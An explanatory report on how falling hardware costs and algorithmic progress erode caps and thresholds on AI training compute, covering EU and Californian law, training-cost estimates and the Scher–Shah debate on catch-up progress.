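# Falling training costs and how long a cap on AI training compute can be enforced

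## What a compute cap limits and why it may weaken with time

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. It is meant to keep AI below a chosen level of ability by limiting a resource that training requires. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would impose such a cap, and laws in the European Union and California already use computation as a criterion for which models need extra scrutiny. A common objection is that any fixed limit weakens over time. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a training run that only a few companies could afford when the limit was written becomes affordable to many more.

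### Training and how to measure it

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer sets through training. The computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

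A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. As a rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, that stage takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The similar term FLOPS means operations per second, a measure of speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because some rules apply to the speed of a cluster of chips and others to the total operations in a training run. The caps discussed here apply to the total. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. One such chip would need about 8,000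 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is why developers connect thousands of them in a cluster. A cluster of 16,000 chips would take about six months, and one of 2,000 would take about four years. The total is the same in both cases, so a developer with few chips can still break a cap by training for longer.

### Why regulators count compute

Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger for a pause, because a test can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. A compute cap also lets an authority step in before anyone has a dangerous model to steal, leak or sell, because a developer has to plan a large run and secure the chips for it before the model exists.

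Compute is also unusually easy to observe and withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as detectable, because large runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of power; excludable, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips; and quantifiable. Training data and algorithms have these properties to a much lesser degree because they are information that anyone can copy. For international agreements, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their narrow supply chain as more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

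A FLOP count is convenient, but it measures the computation used to train a model and only indirectly reflects what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk. The question of how long a cap can last arises because the link between training compute and the resulting model is indirect.

A cap on training compute is meant to keep developers below a certain level of AI ability, which this report calls the capability ceiling. Ceiling-scale training is a run just large enough to reach that ceiling with the methods available at the time. The hope is that AI stays below the ceiling while researchers work out how to make more capable systems safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP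 and allows for a wait of decades.

Companies have begun to discuss a similar, voluntary approach. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits and that each laboratory not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects a model's ability more closely than a FLOP count does, but it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and is known only once training is under way, whereas a chip order is known beforehand.

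### The thresholds now in law

The compute thresholds in EU and US state law all trigger obligations to the authorities or the public, and none is a cap. A developer that meets those obligations may train as large a model as it likes.

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which places it in a class of models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also place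 a model in the class if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The American figure is ten times higher. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law mostly requires disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.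 New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it uses California's definition of the models it covers. A federal executive order of October 2023 also included a reporting rule tied to compute, but the government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari points out that both EU and US rules have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

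People who want these thresholds changed disagree about whether to raise or lower them. The EU threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Euronews (2025) had already reported that CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, considered the threshold outdated and wanted it raised. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants a threshold below 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and warned that a threshold at that level can miss capable models. The company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*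 (2026), a report on the disclosure by the Chinese news site IT之家.

Both complaints can be right, because they concern different purposes. The EU threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones. As the most advanced models improve, a fixed threshold also covers models that no longer match them, which is a reason to raise it. McCandlish is concerned with what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against others. A cap is also meant to limit what models can do, so it has to come down if a given ability takes less compute every year.

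### Two kinds of erosion

A cap can lose its grip in two ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The first concerns runs above the cap. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million in chip time. Suppose also that price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, doubles every two years. (The numbers here and below are invented for illustration.) The forbidden run then costs $50 million after two years and $25 million after four. The cap still prohibits the same runs, but more organisations could afford to break it, simply because hardware prices have fallen. Falling prices can also weaken a rule that includes a dollar threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes an early version of New York's law that covered models only if they took more than 10^26 operations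 and their compute cost more than $100 million. Under such a test, cheaper chips alone would have taken some runs out of the law's reach.

The second kind occurs in training runs that comply with the cap. Suppose that reaching the capability ceiling takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP when a cap of 10^25 FLOP comes into force, which leaves a threefold margin. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, reaching the ceiling takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 7.5 × 10^24 after two. The run is then legal, so even perfect inspection would not prevent it. In general, if reaching the ceiling initially takes M times the cap and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a legal run can reach the ceiling after log M / log g years. When the requirement halves each year (g = 2), a threefold margin lasts about 1.6 years, a tenfold margin 3.3 years and a thousandfold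 margin about ten, so each extra year of protection requires the cap to start out twice as strict.

Vladimir Nesov, an independent commentator, gave rough numbers for a real case in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about Anthropic's disclosure. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that arrived later in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, then a new model of the same level would need about 10^26 FLOP. On these numbers, a cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have blocked the first model but allowed an equally capable one some months later, which is the second kind of erosion. Both inputs are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic's disclosure showed that outsiders had tended to guess too high.

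An authority can respond to the second kind by lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better methods to make any fixed threshold outdated soon, and suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend its threshold when "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. Lowering the threshold closes the legal route again, but the authority then has to police smaller and cheaper runs. In the example, over four years, better methods cut the compute needed for ceiling-scale training to a sixteenth, and cheaper chips cut the price of each operation to a quarter. A run that cost $30 million at the start now costs less than $500,000. Even if the cap is still set at the right level, the authority now has to stop people who could never have afforded the original run.

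Cheaper training lets more actors reach a given capability (the access effect) and lets each actor reach a higher capability for the same money (the performance effect). A cap blocks part of the performance effect, because a law-abiding developer cannot spend its savings on a run larger than the cap allows. The rest comes from better methods, which make a run of the permitted size more capable, and a cap alone does not prevent this.

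California's legislature anticipated the access effect when it passed SB 53. In the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that a cap has a limited life runs as follows.

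1. Hardware gets cheaper: a dollar buys more computation each year.
2. Methods improve: a given capability takes less compute each year.
3. Small developers can use both gains, and not only the large companies where most of the progress happens.
4. Both gains continue while a cap is in force.
5. As ceiling-scale training gets cheaper, more actors can attempt it, and inspectors have more to monitor.
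6. Monitoring has a limit: beyond some number of actors, or below some size of cluster, inspectors will miss runs that matter.
7. Therefore a cap can hold AI below a given ceiling only for a limited time.

The first two premises combine by multiplication: if price-performance rises by a factor of h each year and the compute requirement falls by a factor of g, the cost of ceiling-scale training falls by a factor of g × h, so even modest rates compound quickly. The third premise is needed because a trend observed at the richest laboratories may not hold for a university or a small firm. The fourth concerns conditions under a cap, which do not yet exist. Large training runs and demand for chips have both helped drive the progress in the first two premises, and a cap would shrink the largest runs and perhaps the demand for chips.

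The fifth and sixth move from economics to policing, and people who accept the first four can still disagree about them, as two commenters did in the forum thread on Anthropic's figures. Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI, would have made advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The commenter backslashN took the new figures to mean that unmonitored compute (AI chips that no inspector tracks) might soon be enough to do harm, or might be already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which the figures do not show.

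The conclusion gives no number of years, and "limited" could mean three or forty, depending on the two rates, how far the ceiling is above the cap at the start, and how small a cluster inspectors can find. A cap can stop working in two ways. A legal training run can reach the ceiling, or the authority can keep lowering the cap until it can no longer find violators.

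## What a fixed amount of training compute costs

Four quantities set the price of a training run: the number of operations, the peak speed of the chips, the share of that speed they reach in practice (their utilisation), and the hourly rent for a chip.

cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price

Chip speed is in operations per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the bracket gives the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. Dividing the size of the run by that number gives chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rent gives the cost in dollars, regardless of the size of the cluster. An H100 running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second completes about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, needs about 690,000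 chip-hours, which cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and one at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

Rents in late 2026 are higher than the round figure of two dollars an hour. The financial news site EconoTimes put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Cost is proportional to rent, so the 10^26 run costs about $205 million at that price.

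### Checking the formula against two real runs

DeepSeek-V3, a language model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, became famous for its low training cost. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million.

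For DeepSeek-V3, the formula's estimate is about a fifth too low. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active weight per token, that makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for which the formula gives 2.3 million chip-hours and $4.6 million. The formula assumes 40% utilisation, but the real number of hours corresponds to about 33%.

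Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly the same number of chip-hours per operation as DeepSeek's run. Llama uses all 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Josephson gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the final run, which implies a utilisation of about 34%. DeepSeek's run was cheap because it needed less than a tenth as many operations, and its hardware made little difference.

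A utilisation of one third raises every estimate by a fifth:

| Size of run | $2.00 an hour, 40% utilisation | $2.95 an hour, 40% utilisation | $2.95 an hour, one-third utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | $205 million | $246 million |

### The rest of the bill

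All these figures cover only the final run. Before that run, a developer tests methods in many smaller runs, and some large runs fail and have to start again. The developer also pays researchers and engineers, and buys or prepares data.

Experiments can easily cost as much as the run they prepare for. Josephson notes that leading laboratories now consider experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s small. Three hundred H100s working for a year use 2.6 million chip-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek-V3's final run. A year of experiments on that many chips would roughly double the compute bill for a project the size of DeepSeek-V3.

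The research group Epoch AI found in February 2026 that compute accounts for most of AI companies' expenses (*Data Insights*). Across a whole company, staff, data and everything else therefore cost less than compute. Together, the two findings suggest that a full project costs two to four times as much as its final run, or about $40 million to $80 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP at November's rent. This range is rough, partly because company accounts include the compute that serves customers, so staff probably take a larger share of a development project than of the company's total spending. Experiments also need not grow in proportion to the final run.

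The low end of the range matters most for a compute cap, because a developer who repeats a published recipe can skip most of the experiments and pay little more than the price of the final run. The developer still needs people who can carry out the run. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cautions that large-scale training is a hard engineering problem and that access to compute does not guarantee a powerful model.

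### How fast chips improve per dollar

The longest record of price-performance is Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100) released between 2006 and 2021. Across all of them, computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years (uncertainty range 1.5 to 3.1 years), which means it grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The study's preferred figure is about 2.5 years even for AI, because laboratories were moving towards better chips over the period, which makes the hardware they used seem to improve faster than hardware in general.

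Newer estimates show faster growth in price-performance. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, so chips that sell more count for more. By this measure, price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023 after inflation (range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI (2026) gave the same rate in an update of 5 November.

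Growth was very uneven over this period. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100 generation. Twelve quarters of data with one big change of chip generation in the middle are weak evidence for a yearly rate, but a longer comparison on the same page gives the average some support. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar. Over the nine years between the two chips, that is also about 1.49 times a year.

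Not every developer can buy at these prices. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while the GB300 offers 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, and an outside customer would pay more.

The figures also leave out the server around the chip, the building and the electricity. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is about 74 cents an hour, a quarter of November's rent. The rest of the rent covers other equipment, power, idle time, borrowing and profit, none of which necessarily gets cheaper when chips do.

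### What counts as one operation

Part of the gain in speed comes from less exact arithmetic. Numbers stored in fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data moved to and from memory, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The H100's peak speed used above is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit ones. Models still train well with the less precise numbers, and chip designers have taken advantage of this.

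According to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, the speed of AI hardware at a fixed width of 16 bits grew by 36% a year, and number formats designed for machine learning added to that. Pilz and colleagues estimate that this specialisation improved price-performance by up to a further factor of ten. This gain cannot be repeated indefinitely, because three halvings take the width from 32 bits to 4, and there is little left to cut below that.

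A cap based on a plain count of FLOP treats an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore complete a run of the permitted size with as little as half the chip time and money. An authority that estimates the size of a run from chip-hours could also underestimate it, because the same cluster could have performed twice as many operations in the same months. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the width of the numbers, so a chip's measured performance doesn't rise just because it does narrower arithmetic faster. Its figure of 49% a year therefore leaves out most of what a developer saves by moving to a narrower format.

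Training in 8 bits can save less money than the chip's specifications suggest. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits and Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 16, yet both runs completed about the same number of operations per chip-hour. DeepSeek used only about 16% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed, probably because a mixture of experts makes chips exchange a lot of data, which is slow on the H800's weaker links.

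### Rents rose in 2026

Better chips make training cheaper for renters only if rents reflect the improvement, and in 2026 rents mostly rose. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, shows that prices for one-year H100 contracts fell about 45%, from $2.70–$3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10–$2.70, only about a fifth below its level three years earlier.

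H100 rents rose, although most of the market had expected them to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to a surge in demand, above all from AI agents and from image and video generation, combined with shortages throughout the supply chain. Contract prices for some types of memory reached four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some operators then delayed or dropped new clusters. Production capacity for the most advanced chips was also tight, and data centre space and gas turbines became more expensive.

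The shortage affected small buyers too. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold under discussion, would take about 15 months on 64 H100s, so even a developer training at that threshold could have had the money but found no GPUs to rent.

Later in the year, prices swung widely but did not return to their 2025 low. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an H100 on the trading platform Ornn cost $2.69 an hour in early August and $3.28 on 7 September. In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Using the advertised price instead of the rental average raises the estimated cost of a 10^26 run from $190 million to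 $245 million.

There are signs that the shortage is easing, but the price data are mixed. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers and several weeks of falling rents. Two days earlier, EconoTimes had published prices showing that the B300, the newest chip on its list, had dropped by 5.7% in a week, while the H100, H200 and B200 had all risen.

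Renting a newer chip did not avoid the problem either. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. In September it cost about twice as much to rent, so each operation was slightly cheaper. By late November, owners were charging more than three times as much for a B200 as for an H100, which more than offset the gain in performance and made each operation about 40% more expensive.

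Chip rents fell for two years after the shortage of 2023 and 2024 as new supply arrived, and they may well fall again. A shortage delays the saving from better chips. If better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, a 40% rise in rent cancels one year of progress. Rents on one-year contracts rose by about that much between October 2025 and March 2026.

### How long hardware alone would take

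If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million today, its cost must fall 14-fold to reach $10 million. If rents follow price-performance over the long term, and price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, this would take log 14 / log 1.4, or 7.8 years. It would take 6.6 years at 1.49 times a year, and 9.5 years if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years. Starting from November's price of $205 million adds a little over a year to the 7.8-year estimate.

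Training costs have fallen much faster than cheaper chips alone would explain. With cheaper chips alone, it would be most of a decade before a run of that size came within a $10 million budget. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to a set accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Hardware improving 1.4-fold a year explains less than a fourfold fall over those four years, and most of the remaining factor of 50 came from methods that needed less computation.

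## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

That image classifier's 50-fold gain over four years works out to about 2.7-fold a year. For language models, researchers' estimates of the yearly factor range from 3 to 60. At the low end, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two years, and at the high end in about seven months. Some of this spread comes from thin data, and the rest from researchers using "algorithmic progress" to mean different things.

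### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. If one company trains the first model at a given level with 10^25 FLOP, and another developer matches it a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress that year was tenfold. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in the best attainable capability from better methods, with compute held fixed.

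Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly from release dates, test scores and training compute figures. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating how good a model would have been if its developer had used last year's methods with this year's compute. Nobody carried out that run, so researchers usually train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

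The two rates can differ. A follower knows that the result is possible, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). But if adding compute improves frontier models less and less, the leader may depend on better methods even more than followers do.

Catch-up progress determines how many actors can reach a given capability, because a university or a small state does not need to get there first. It only needs the known method that takes the least compute to match what others already have. Which rate matters for a cap depends on whether an existing model has already reached the capability ceiling. If one has, catch-up progress determines how soon a legal training run can do the same. If none has, frontier progress determines when the first developer reaches it, and catch-up progress determines how quickly others follow.

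### Estimates by Ho and co-authors

The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This figure is now mainly of historical interest because it leaves out reinforcement learning and the data end before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

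Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to whole models. A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, is often useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long period. They therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks in one formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

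C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because different models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the method can place models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best available model has risen by about 0.55 units a year.

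The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by a given factor, and b is the quality of the methods. If better methods raise b by Δb in a year, capability at fixed compute rises by Δb (frontier progress), and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k) (catch-up progress). Both rates therefore describe the same improvement in this model.

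To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that differed in size but not in method. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. At fixed compute, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual pace. If compute had stayed fixed and methods had kept improving at that rate, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken about three and a half years instead of less than two and a half.

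The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA family alone gives a factor of 5, LLaMA 2 gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed and trusted it less. They also estimated k from every model with known compute, which gave a factor of only 2.7. This estimate is biased downwards because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to compute.

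In an appendix, they checked the result directly by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide, selected the models in each band that used less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to these. The compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered this check less reliable than their main method, and the results support that view. The two highest figures come from neighbouring bands that share models, as do two of the lowest, so a few unusual models can affect several results at once. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that comparison implies that the compute needed falls more than 200 million-fold a year.

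### Scher's estimate from the cheapest models

Scher's main method was much the same as the one in the appendix. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks. The calculation had four steps.

1. Choose a series of capability levels: index scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65.
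2. At each level, go through the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all those before it.
3. Plot the compute of these record-setters on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly fall in compute at that level.
4. Combine the slopes into one figure.

| Index score of at least | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute | Scher's weight |
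|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

The median slope corresponds to a factor of 16 a year. For the other headline figure, Scher averaged the slopes, weighting each level by his own judgement and giving no weight to levels with only two record-setters. This gives a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60.

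The level of 45 accounts for much of the difference between the weighted mean and the median. All six models that set records at this level appeared within seven months of 2025. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. Methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Without this level, the weighted mean would be about 25 instead of 57, while the median would hardly change, so the median summarizes the table better.

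As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion weights, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, including an allowance for later training. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and outperformed the older model when allowed to reason at length. Training compute therefore fell 11-fold, equivalent to about 47-fold a year. This shows that the compute needed can fall much faster than threefold a year without a change of developer, though one pair of models from one company can't establish a general rate.

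Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is lower than the headline figure, at 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200. He counted distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main analysis. Including them makes more sense for catch-up progress, because followers will use existing models to train new ones unless someone prevents it. Leaving them out made little difference to the earlier result, since Ho and colleagues' estimate only went from 6 to about 5 when they put them back.

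### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in an exchange with Scher that the results of Scher's analysis depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people in the field think their developers used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. It is easy to match a wasteful model with less compute, and doing so is little evidence of how fast others could match a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Shah wanted separate rates for matching the two kinds of model.

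Scher repeated the calculation without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he pointed out that removing what was effectively one model, Grok 3, had still changed the mean a good deal, and he preferred the median.

His distinction still matters for a cap, even though it did not explain the results. Suppose an authority uses the first model to reach the capability ceiling to estimate how much compute is needed to reach it. If that model's developer wasted compute, a more careful developer can already reach the ceiling with much less, so the margin is smaller from the start than the authority believes.

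Shah also objected to how widely the results varied. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, one level gave a yearly factor of 1.15 and another gave 19,400. When he included the least reliable estimates, one level gave more than 10^16. Shah concluded that the method was too sensitive to choices that should not matter. Scher replied that he distrusted any exact number because of the spread, but that most of the results were still above the old figure of 3.

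Another problem is that scores can improve faster than ability. Developers increasingly train with popular benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer, cheaper model may match an older one's score without being as useful. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) offers some indirect evidence. The company rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relies on private questions or answers, and the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. The gap would widen like this if trailing developers had tuned their models to public tests, but the new version also has harder and different tasks, which could have widened it on their own.

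Despite these objections, Shah agreed with Scher that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up progress. He thought Scher's range of 16 to 26 a year, found at three of the middle levels, was a reasonable though perhaps slightly high estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah both turned their views into forecasts. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 on the index of the time and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each then predicted the smallest amount of compute used to train any model that would score 65 by 29 September 2026.

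Scher's central guess was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's was 3 × 10^23, with a range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The central guesses imply a 20-fold and a 13-fold fall in one year. At November's rent and a utilisation of one third, the final run would cost about $470,000 on Scher's guess and $750,000 on Shah's, compared with about $9 million for the original model. Shah added that his forecast would probably overstate true catch-up progress, because it was about scores.

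Nobody can settle these forecasts as written, because the scale has changed. Artificial Analysis introduced version 4 of its index in January 2026 and version 5 in October. The best model on the October version, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58, so a score of 65 no longer represents the same capability as it did in 2025. To settle them, someone would have to run the 2025 tests on small models released before the deadline and estimate how much compute each had needed. Until then, neither forecast is evidence for a particular rate. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which tracks capability on one continuous scale and would suit a new forecast better.

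### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

All of these estimates depend on knowing how much compute went into each model, which leading companies keep secret. Outsiders infer it from chip counts, prices and how fast a model answers. Anthropic gave them a rare chance to check their estimates when it disclosed that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish added that some models took well under that amount and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted, whereas most of the compute figures in Scher's data cover only pre-training.

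Nesov's revision in the same thread shows how large the errors can be. He had guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he considered a quarter of that compute and halved his hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s. The hardware estimate fell less because he now assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower. He also stressed the word "most", since the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

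Overestimates of compute distort the estimated rate of progress only if the error grows or shrinks over time. If outsiders put every model's compute at four times its true value, the line through the data moves up but keeps its slope. If the estimates for 2023 were right but those for 2026 are four times too high, the true yearly factor is larger by a factor of the cube root of four, about 1.6, which would turn an estimate of 6 into nearly 10. In Scher's method, progress looks too fast if the overestimate is for the first record-setter at a capability level, and too slow if it is for the last.

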